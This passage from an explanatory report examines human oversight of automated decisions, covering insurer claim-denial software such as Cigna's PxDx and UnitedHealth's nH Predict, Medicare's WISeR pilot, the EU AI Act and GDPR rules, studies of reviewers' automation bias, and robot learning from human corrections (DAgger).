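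Van Terheyden appealed, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. He then asked for an external review. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Few people would spend seven months pursuing $350, and most don't have his medical training.

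### nH Predict and the Lokken case

The facts are more disputed in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, a lawsuit about Medicare Advantage, a privately run but publicly funded alternative to traditional Medicare. Medicare is the federal insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), eight patients or their families say the software compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of six million other patients.

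The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth ends coverage when the software predicts it should end, whatever the patient's doctors advise. They also say that the company set targets to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the predicted length and disciplined or dismissed staff who departed from the predictions. UnitedHealth Group denied all of this in September 2026 in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). It has also told the court that it doesn't use nH Predict to make coverage decisions, and that the case therefore rests on a "faulty premise".

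If the plaintiffs are right, UnitedHealth's review process had a different weakness from PxDx's. Even with the full medical record and enough time to read it, staff would have risked their jobs by acting on it.

So far the court has ruled mainly on which claims can proceed and which documents UnitedHealth must disclose. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal law overrides the state laws behind them, but he let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions, so the dispute is now about whether the company kept that promise.

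A March order from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (*Order*, 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it developed nH Predict, whether it designed the tool to replace doctors' decisions, and how it evaluated staff. The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase makes the allegations more plausible, but it doesn't show that the software caused it or that the additional denials were wrong.

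The plaintiffs have not yet won the right to represent other patients. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave them until 31 December 2026 to ask for it and said the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. She has since extended one deadline and asked the two sides to propose further changes, so these dates may slip.

### Gene Lokken's appeals

Gene Lokken, the lead plaintiff, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. Once the bones had begun to heal, he started physical therapy in a nursing home. UnitedHealth paid for his care from 1 to 20 July, then stopped, saying that more days there were not medically necessary. His family say that the therapist's notes still recorded weakness and that UnitedHealth didn't read them. The company denies this.

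Medicare's appeals process has five stages. The patient appeals to the insurer, then twice to an independent review organisation, then to an administrative law judge, and finally to the Medicare Appeals Council. When an insurer stops covering a nursing-home stay, it must give at least two days' notice, and the patient's first deadline, to request a fast appeal, is noon on the day before coverage ends. Someone as frail as Lokken would probably need a relative or the nursing home to make the request.

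The date of Lokken's death comes from the complaint. The other dates in the table come from Grant (2024), *Declaration of Michelle Grant in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, a list of documents from one of UnitedHealth's lawyers.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 July 2022 | Review organisation's first decision |
| 1 August 2022 | Review organisation's second decision |
| 13 February 2023 | Administrative law judge's decision |
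| 17 July 2023 | Lokken dies |
| 28 August 2023 | Appeals Council's decision |
| 16 November 2023 | Second decision by an administrative law judge |
| 4 January 2024 | New appeal to the Appeals Council |

According to the complaint, the nursing home cost $12,000 to $14,000 a month for the year between the end of his coverage and his death, or roughly $144,000 to $168,000 in all. UnitedHealth accepts that it didn't cover this care but says it doesn't know what the family paid.

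The appeal decisions are under seal, so the reasoning isn't public. The complaint describes the August rejection as a letter from UnitedHealth, but the independent organisation issued its second decision on the same date. If the organisation upheld the denial, as the family's further appeals suggest, it agreed with UnitedHealth that coverage should end, which makes it less certain that the denial was wrong. Whether or not it was wrong, Lokken died before the appeals process ended.

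Even an appeal that succeeds quickly can come too late. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth refused rehabilitation for Darlene Buckner after open-heart surgery in November 2023. A hospital case worker appealed, and Buckner learned the next day that she had won. But she had already gone home and needed a new referral, so it took another four days to get into a nursing facility. By then her condition had worsened, and she was back in hospital eight days later.

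Another plaintiff, Glennette Kell, still had a metal frame immobilising her leg when she got two days' notice that her coverage would end. She won her appeal, but UnitedHealth had issued a second denial the day before that decision. She lost her next appeal and paid about $10,000. After a later operation, she went home rather than enter a nursing facility and face more denials. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth routinely restarts the process this way, but the company denies the allegation.

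A right to appeal moves the work of checking a decision from the insurer to the patient. While recovering from an illness or injury, the patient has to suspect an error, find the records and meet the deadlines, and has to pay for care or go without it in the meantime. Judge Tunheim gave this some weight when he allowed the plaintiffs to sue before finishing every stage of appeal, because they had suffered irreparable injury and finishing would be futile, as Snowbeck reports in *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*.

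Appeals are also a poor source of feedback. As the plaintiffs point out, the people who decide appeals can restore one patient's benefits but can't order an insurer to change how it uses its software. The next patient may receive the same denial and have to file a separate appeal.

### What reversal rates show

The plaintiffs say that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". They base this on their belief that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal, which UnitedHealth disputes. They also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. The 0.2% figure comes from an analysis by KFF, a health policy research organisation, of 2021 data on plans that people buy for themselves on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, not on Medicare Advantage plans.

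Appeals are more common in Medicare Advantage, though still unusual. In 2023 its insurers decided nearly 50 million requests for prior authorization, or approval before treatment, and denied 3.2 million. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. The article also reports federal findings that insurers reversed about 95% of appealed denials of nursing-facility stays, and 97% of the appealed denials that naviHealth had handled.

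None of these figures gives the error rate among all denials, because nobody has rechecked the ones that patients didn't appeal. The table shows the range of possible error rates, assuming that every reversal corrected a real error and every denial upheld on appeal was right. The lowest rate applies if all the unappealed denials were correct, and the highest if they were all wrong. The Cigna figures come from a congressional committee's inquiry, as ProPublica reported.

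| | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2023 | 12% | 80% | 10% | 98% |
| Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans | 20% | 80% | 16% | 96% |
| Figures in the Lokken complaint | 0.2% | 90% | 0.2% | Nearly 100% |

The true error rate is probably well below the reversal rate, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. But illness and lack of money also stop people from appealing, and those people's cases may be just as strong.

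A denial can be reasonable when it is made and still be reversed later, for example because the patient's doctor sends in records that were missing the first time. The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth usually gives up or pays when a case reaches a judge. If so, those reversals are weak evidence about whether the denials were right. Even a reliable error rate for denials wouldn't be nH Predict's error rate, because that would also have to include its predictions for patients who kept their coverage.

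A better method is to have independent experts review a random sample of denials. The inspector general of the US health department did this for denials that large Medicare Advantage insurers issued during one week in June 2019. In 13% of the prior authorization denials, the request had met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 90%, although the sample predates much of the use of nH Predict and covers all kinds of care. If the same share applied to the 3.2 million denials in 2023, over 400,000 would have been wrong, which is more than the total number of appeals.

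High reversal rates still count against the insurers. If an insurer reverses four in five of the denials it has to reconsider, its first review failed in most of those cases, even if its other denials were sound.

### Rules that require a clinician to decide

Under California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional can deny care as medically unnecessary. Insurers can use AI to help, but it must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not just data about groups. Medicare Advantage plans answer mainly to similar federal rules. Since 2024 they have had to consider each patient's circumstances, and a health professional with relevant expertise must review a medical denial before the plan issues it. Medicare has also told insurers that they can't end post-hospital care solely because of a predicted length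 of stay.

These rules do more to improve the information behind a decision than to address reviewers' time and incentives. A doctor could hardly meet a duty to consider each patient's circumstances while signing fifty denials without opening a file. But neither rule sets a minimum review time, and a doctor whose employer tracks how many cases they clear each month, as Cigna did, still has a reason to hurry.

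Enforcement is another weakness. When ProPublica published its investigation, California already required a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims, and a former state insurance commissioner doubted that a review lasting seconds could comply. A former Cigna executive said the company's lawyers had approved PxDx. Regulators would be more likely to catch this practice if they checked computer logs to see whether reviewers had opened the files, since the signatures look the same either way.

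### The WISeR pilot

Until 2026, traditional Medicare rarely required approval before treatment. That January, it began testing the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) in six states. Six companies use AI to help check requests for 13 types of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain. Only licensed clinicians can recommend refusing payment, according to the *Financial Express* article "US Medicare is testing AI to review care".

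There are good reasons to check some of these treatments. The same article cites KFF's finding that they cost traditional Medicare $12.3 billion in 2024, including $10.3 billion for skin substitutes, which are used to cover wounds. Average spending each time a patient received a skin substitute had risen from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200. Paying such bills without question would invite fraud. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the development of PxDx, argues more broadly that some care is unnecessary or even harmful, and that everyone gains when refusing it lowers the cost of health care.

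WISeR gives its companies a share of the savings from the care they deny. HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry* (2026) reports that Medicare says it will penalise the companies for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates. The penalty for high appeal rates may be a weak restraint because most patients don't appeal, so a company could issue many wrong denials and still have a low rate.

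Early results show that patients are getting less of the targeted care. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a study of the six states by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett. In the first six months, visits for steroid injections into the spine fell by 15.0% and visits for the other treatments by 19.5%, relative to the rest of the country. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The fall may also include patients whose doctors decided not to ask for approval, in which case no reviewer sees the case and the patient has no denial to appeal.

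Patients who do get approval can also face delays and extra travel. Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma, normally drives two and a half hours each way for a spinal injection. According to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*, he arrived in February to find that he now needed approval, and had to come back about a month later, which brought his driving time for one injection to ten hours.

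Individual stories don't show how common such delays are, but Medicare's records suggest the problems were widespread. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the records by suing. In the first three months, Medicare asked at least four of the six companies for information or a plan to correct problems, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. Critics of WISeR also argue that a clinician's sign-off offers little protection, because busy clinicians tend to defer to the AI. The results so far can't settle this because they don't show how long the clinicians spend on a case or how often they disagree with the software.

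### Automatic approval and human denial

One response is to let software approve requests but never deny them. Cohere Health, which runs WISeR's reviews in Texas, says its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. Outsiders cannot easily test this claim. Officials estimated that 62% of requests in Texas were approved on the first try, which leaves a large share for the clinicians.

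The principle is sound because a mistaken approval usually just costs the insurer money, while a mistaken denial can keep a patient from recovering. Insurers also approve most requests. In Medicare Advantage in 2023, they denied only about 6%. If software had correctly approved all the others, the same staff could have spent about 16 times as long on each remaining case. Real software would do less well, but patients with straightforward requests would still get an answer sooner.

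Cigna says, though, that PxDx also approved claims automatically. According to the former employees, the problem was with the claims it didn't approve, which reached the doctors as denials ready to sign, with no requirement that anyone read them. Human review of denials is only useful if the reviewer sees the patient's records and can approve the claim without a penalty. It also helps if the reviewer sees the records before the software's recommendation, just as the radiologists in the Swedish trial saw the scans before the marks on them.

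Muney objected that individual reviews would mean hiring many more doctors, which would raise the cost of insurance. He is probably right that a full review isn't worth it for a $135 claim. But an insurer can avoid having doctors sign medical judgements they haven't made. It can pay such claims, as Cigna used to, and it could also publish the conditions for which it covers each test, so that patients know before they have one.

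For more expensive care, insurers could test their reviewers with planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries. An insurer could take claims that independent doctors agree it should pay, mix them in with the proposed denials, and count how many of them its own doctors approve. If PxDx worked as the former employees described, Cigna's doctors would have approved none of the planted claims.

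## The European Union's legal duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require human oversight of every AI system it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit, border control and policing. The requirement was due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed it by at least sixteen months. Nobody can measure its effects yet, but experiments and older government systems give some idea of what to expect.

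### What a reviewer must be able to do

The Act splits responsibility between a system's provider, usually the company that develops it, and its deployer, the organisation that uses it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the main oversight rule with the 2026 amendments, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, a reviewer must be able to:

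- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions
- stay aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

A reviewer can have all these abilities and still fail to use them in time, as in the Uber crash. Article 14 sets no minimum review time or detection rate. A regulator could still argue that oversight that never catches anything isn't "effective", but would have no numerical standard to enforce.

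For most systems, the Act also lets the provider choose whether the reviewer is in the loop or on the loop, provided that the oversight suits the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

The AI Act is one of the few laws to mention a psychological bias, automation bias, by name. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that placing this duty on providers doesn't adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides how many cases each reviewer must clear in an hour. Awareness is also a weak remedy, as Skitka's flight-simulator experiment showed. Green (2022) cites research in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* in which the bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output.

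Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, which includes picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The value of the second check depends on whether the reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and wrongly rejects 5% of correct ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of false matches get through, though about 10% of correct matches are rejected. But if the same lookalikes fool both reviewers, close to 20% of false matches could get through, and the second reviewer would add almost no protection.

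EU or national law can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A false match in these settings can lead to arrest or deportation, and there is evidence that police need the check. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which officers judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were. Even when the rule is waived, police searching recorded footage can't make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output.

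### What the deployer owes

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The word "authority" would matter in a dispute like the one over UnitedHealth's nH Predict software, because a reviewer who risks dismissal for disagreeing with a prediction has little real authority. Article 26 doesn't mention time for review, although a court might count it as part of "support".

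Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or rights, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. These logs could help a regulator, but they record what the system did and may not show whether a reviewer opened the file before signing.

The people affected also have rights. A deployer must tell them when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Under *Article 86* of the AI Act, they can then demand a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. To answer honestly, an organisation that signed refusals in batches would have to say that the software did nearly all the work.

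BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from a federation of European consumer groups, argues that people can't challenge an unfair decision if they don't know how an organisation reached it. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation but not to a new decision. It applies only if the decision significantly affects someone who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and if no other EU law gives them the same right. As with insurance appeals, the person affected has to suspect a problem and start the process.

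### New dates and unfinished standards

The EU changed the timetable in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates for high-risk systems:

| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
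|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment, education and biometrics | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement doesn't obviously cover the right to an explanation, which is in a different part of the Act. But that right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't take effect until December 2027, so it seems doubtful that anyone can rely on it before then.

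On 19 May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) describes them as influential but not strictly binding. They don't cover how to carry out oversight, and guidance on that is due later (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026). According to the law firm Arthur Cox, adding a human reviewer doesn't stop a system from being high-risk under the guidelines, because it doesn't change what the system is for.

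Much of the practical detail will come from technical standards, which, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, translate legal requirements into specifications. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply. A standard on quality management has applied since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, but the one on human oversight is still a draft.

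DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the edition from Germany's standards body, was open for comment from August to 7 October. It has sections on reaction time, overloaded reviewers, testing for automation bias and keeping biometric reviewers independent, all of which Article 14 leaves vague. There may be little chance to improve the framework before companies start using it. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a fast-track procedure that lets the European standards bodies skip the final vote on an AI Act standard if the consultation goes well. They then leave comments from the consultation for the next version.

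Even a good standard will be hard to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that ordinary compliance testing can't easily test whether oversight is effective. An inspector can check in an afternoon that a stop button exists and that staff attended a course, but would need to run an experiment to find out whether those staff notice errors.

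### When a score counts as the decision

Until the new rules apply, Europeans rely mainly on an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. In most of these cases the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

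The word "solely" creates a loophole, because an organisation can add a person who signs whatever the computer produces. Regulators have tried to close it. Green quotes the UK's data protection office, which says that a decision doesn't escape Article 22 just because a human has "rubber-stamped" it. Some official guidance even treats decisions as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the machine too often. This test is risky because frequent agreement can also mean that the machine is usually right.

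The EU's Court of Justice took a different approach in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-reference agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA explained the method only in general terms, treating the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

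The Court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. If only the lender's final step counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score to the applicant, and the lender couldn't explain it because it hadn't calculated it.

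After SCHUFA, Article 22 can apply even when a human signs off at the end of the process, depending on how much the score determines the outcome. The score counts as the decision if a bank employee refuses nearly everyone below a certain score, but it is probably just advice if the employee weighs it against an applicant's income and savings and regularly reaches a different answer. The Court gave no percentage, so there will be disputes about cases in between.

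Under a second ruling, in February 2025, people subject to such decisions can demand an understandable account of the procedure and principles that produced the result. This is partly why a contribution published by AlgoSoc describes the AI Act's right to an explanation as overshadowed by the GDPR's. The AI Act's right is more useful when a human really takes part in the decision, because Article 22 of the GDPR then does not apply.

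### Green's objections

Both laws assume that a person who is properly involved will protect the people affected. Green tested this assumption by collecting 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". His collection isn't a random sample, and ten of the documents concern just two kinds of risk-scoring tool used in the United States. It includes the Commission's proposal for the AI Act but predates the final Act.

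Green first objects that people usually can't do what these policies ask. They follow bad advice and reject good advice, and explanations can increase their trust in wrong recommendations. Green also extends Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to judges and social workers. Agencies adopted algorithms because they predict better than these workers, who still have to check the algorithms' recommendations.

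His second objection is political. Officials can keep using a flawed algorithm if they can answer every criticism of it by pointing to the human who checks it. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, in which case its errors matter.

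Oversight also shifts blame. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The city's police chief blamed the investigation, not the software, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators had been careless and shared the blame, but the chief and his colleagues had chosen to give them such an unreliable tool. The case at least partly fits Elish's concept of a moral crumple zone.

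*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the casual use of "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because companies can use the phrase to make a system sound safe without showing what the human achieves. The paper also notes that a proposed EU law on AI liability, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. That exclusion would have given companies a legal reason to add a human in name only.

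### What reviewers actually did

The Commission's own scientists have produced some of the strongest evidence against relying on human oversight. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the EU's Joint Research Centre, describes an experiment in which about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some worked with an AI that discriminated, and others with one programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. With the fair AI their choices were less biased by gender, but their own prejudices still affected the results.

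In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and they wanted guidance on when to override the AI. An experiment can't reproduce the consequences of a real hire or loan, so people may have taken less care than they would at work. Their job was also nearly impossible, because discrimination is a pattern across many decisions and they saw one case at a time. Suppose an AI recommends the man in 60% of evenly matched pairs. In ten pairs, it would recommend six men on average, but a fair AI would recommend six or more about 38% of the time. An auditor with a thousand pairs would easily spot the problem.

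From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. People in the third profile, whom the system rated as furthest from finding work, were eligible for the least help. A clerk sat with each person, entered the answers and could change the profile, but clerks changed only about 0.6% of profiles. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a study by Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz for the digital rights group Panoptykon, found that clerks were short of time, worried about having to justify a change to their superiors, and tended to see the computer as objective.

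A low override rate limits how many errors clerks can have corrected, though it doesn't prove that they missed any. If 5% of the profiles were wrong, clerks corrected at most 12% of the errors, even if every change they made was right. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, a profile that clerks leave unchanged more than 99% of the time looks very much like the decision itself. The clerks' oversight played no part in ending the system, which Poland dropped in 2019 after its constitutional court objected to the government setting the rules by regulation instead of by statute.

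Officials who override an algorithm don't always improve on it. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often reject a risk score's recommendation to release someone before trial. Judges also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives a more favourable view of judges. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 1,900 early cases in which a judge decided whether to release an arrested person or require cash bail. In a random half, the judge also received the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on the person's age and criminal history. The score made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what people did after release. It may have led to milder decisions for women and stricter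 ones for men it rated as risky, but the researchers treated this evidence as only suggestive.

That comparison tests whether the score helped the judge, but oversight depends on whether the judge improved on the score. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis of the trial, found that following the algorithm alone would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge made, with or without the score. It would also have imposed unnecessary cash bail on non-white people more often than on white people. This is good evidence that a human decision-maker can be worth keeping, though it comes from one court in one county, and nobody can observe what someone kept in jail would have done if released.

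The clearest evidence that overrides can help comes from child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible abuse or neglect decide which families to investigate. Software called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives them a score that predicts whether authorities will remove the child from home within two years. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of these decisions. If staff had followed the scores alone, the share of Black children referred for investigation would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children, but the actual gap was 9 points.

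A smaller gap doesn't prove that decisions were better, because investigating too few children at risk also does harm, and the study's results on accuracy were more mixed. But other evidence suggests that the staff used good judgement. When a technical fault produced some wrong scores, staff overrode many of them, according to an earlier evaluation that Green acknowledges.

Screening staff in Allegheny heard the caller's allegations, which the software didn't use, and knew which kinds of family situation it handled badly. Polish clerks had little beyond the answers they had just typed into the computer. Article 14 requires that reviewers be able to understand the system's output, but not that they have independent information to compare it with.

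### Institutional oversight

Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, in which an agency must justify using an algorithm before it can do so. The agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable at all, since Green thinks governments should ban some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate the technology becomes. It would then consider how much the decision calls for individual discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

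| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm less trustworthy | Mainly people, with an algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People alone |
| Algorithm more trustworthy | Mainly the algorithm | Mainly people, with an algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

Under Green's proposal, an agency that plans to have people work with an algorithm would have to show by experiment that the combination improves decisions and that people can do the checking expected of them. Green suggests testing members of the public first, because that is quick and cheap, and then testing the officials who will use the system. The agency would publish its case, and an elected body or a public consultation would have to approve it. His model is a rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using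 surveillance technology. After approval, the agency would keep tracking when people override the algorithm, for instance to see whether overrides differ by race.

The Allegheny and Dane County results support the objection that Green is too pessimistic about reviewers, because they weaken his claim that people typically override algorithms for the worse. They do little to weaken his proposal, since they are the kind of evidence he wants agencies to collect. A government that had run both studies in advance would have had good reason to keep people in charge of those decisions.

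Johann Laux offered another reply in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He accepts that reviewers are unreliable and wants to design institutions to account for it, much as democracies do with politicians, by requiring reasons, sharing decisions among several people and limiting how long anyone holds the job. On this view, oversight needs checks on both individual decisions and the institution. That seems right, since a council's approval of a system can't prevent a wrong decision about someone months later.

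Councils and consultations can also approve systems without real scrutiny, particularly when the only expert involved works for the vendor. Small agencies may lack the money for experiments, and test results can go out of date when the software changes. But a basic test of reviewers needn't be large. If an agency planted 50 errors among realistic cases and its reviewers caught 40, it could be fairly confident that they would catch between about two-thirds and nine-tenths of similar errors.

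A test before launch would still miss what happens as people get used to a system. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports experiments in which people relied more over time on AI that gave direct answers, and then failed to notice even obvious errors. Spatola wants agencies to check whether staff can detect failures after repeated use, and to monitor this once the system is running.

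The AI Act already includes parts of what Green wanted. It bans some uses and requires providers to assess risks before selling a high-risk system. It doesn't require an agency to win public approval, and Article 14 doesn't explicitly require anyone to show that reviewers catch errors. The draft standard's section on testing for automation bias could partly fill that gap, but companies don't have to follow the standard if they can show that they comply another way.

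## Robots that learn from human corrections

When staff in Allegheny County overruled a risk score, they changed one decision, but the software would have scored the next similar family the same way. When a person corrects a robot during training, engineers can add the correction to the data the robot learns from. These corrections can fix faults that copying more demonstrations would not. However, correcting the robot takes hours of a skilled person's time, and the robot can learn that person's mistakes.

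### How copying goes wrong

The simplest way to teach a robot a task is to record an expert doing it and train a program to choose the same actions. Engineers call this behavioural cloning. Its weakness is that the recording contains only situations the expert got into. Suppose a robot learning to drive drifts slightly towards the kerb. The expert never drifted that far, so the recording has no example of steering back, and the robot is likely to err again and drift further. Researchers call this compounding error.

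*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how much worse a robot can perform than the expert it learned to imitate. Let *e* be how often the robot chooses differently from the expert in situations the expert reaches. If the task lasts *T* steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, the robot's expected total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as *eT*². The *T* is squared because the robot has up to *T* chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to *T* steps.

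With an error rate of *e* = 0.001 per step and *T* = 100 steps, the robot has roughly a 10% chance of making a mistake, and the mistake can ruin up to 100 steps, so the expected number of ruined steps is at most 10. If each mistake ruined only the step on which it happened, the figure would be 0.1. The bound of 10 is a worst case, but some tasks come fairly close to it. In one example that Ross and colleagues cite, a program predicts each item in a sequence from the item before it. At the same error rate, their formula gives about 4.7 mistakes over 100 steps.

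More demonstrations don't necessarily help. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer in a kart-racing game, on a track the kart could fall off. When the program learned by copying a human expert, adding more of the expert's laps did not improve its driving, because the laps were nearly all alike and the program learned little from them about recovering from its own mistakes.

### Asking the expert about the robot's own mistakes

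Their solution, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), gets the expert's advice on situations that the robot itself reaches. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The expert does the task, and engineers train a first version of the program on the recording.
2. The robot does the task with that program, mistakes included, and records the situations it reaches.
3. The expert says what they would have done in each of those situations.
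4. The engineers add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new version on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep whichever version performs best in tests.

In the kart game, each round added one lap of data, and after 15 rounds the program never fell off the track. Ross and colleagues also tried the video game Super Mario Bros., where the copying program often got stuck against obstacles. Its expert always jumped from further back and so never showed how to get unstuck. With DAgger, the program also got stuck in the early rounds, but the expert's answers for those moments taught later versions to escape.

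For DAgger, the extra cost is at most about *ueT*, plus an amount that doesn't grow with *T*. Here *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the example, *ueT* is 0.1*u*, compared with 10 for copying. If the expert could always limit the damage from a mistake to the equivalent of ten lost steps, *u* would be 10 and the bound would be about 1. But if a mistake can't be undone, as when a robot drops a glass, *u* can be as large as *T*. The bound is then 10 again, so DAgger has no guaranteed advantage over copying.

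The two bounds also use different error rates. For copying, *e* is the error rate in the expert's situations. For DAgger, *e* is the lowest error rate any single program could achieve across all the situations the successive versions reached, which may be messier and harder to learn. If that rate were 0.01 instead of 0.001, and *u* were 10, the DAgger bound would be 10, the same as the bound for copying.

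The proof also assumes that the expert can give the right action for any situation the robot gets into. The number of training rounds must grow roughly in line with *uT*, and the simplest version of the result assumes unlimited practice in each round. The training objective must also be strongly convex, a mathematical property that is generally missing when training the neural networks in modern robots. For these robots, the result explains why correction should help but doesn't guarantee that it will.

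### Letting the person take over

Step 3 is awkward for people because a driver in the original scheme may have to turn a steering wheel that controls the car only some of the time, or not at all. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that people steer by feeling how the car responds. Without that response they may overcorrect, and the program then learns from bad examples.

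In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), the robot drives while the expert watches. When the situation looks unsafe, the expert takes the wheel, steers back to safety and presses a button to return control. Only the expert's actions during these takeovers go into the training data. The expert is therefore on the loop, and a moment of inattention can let a mistake through and leave the robot without a correction to learn from.

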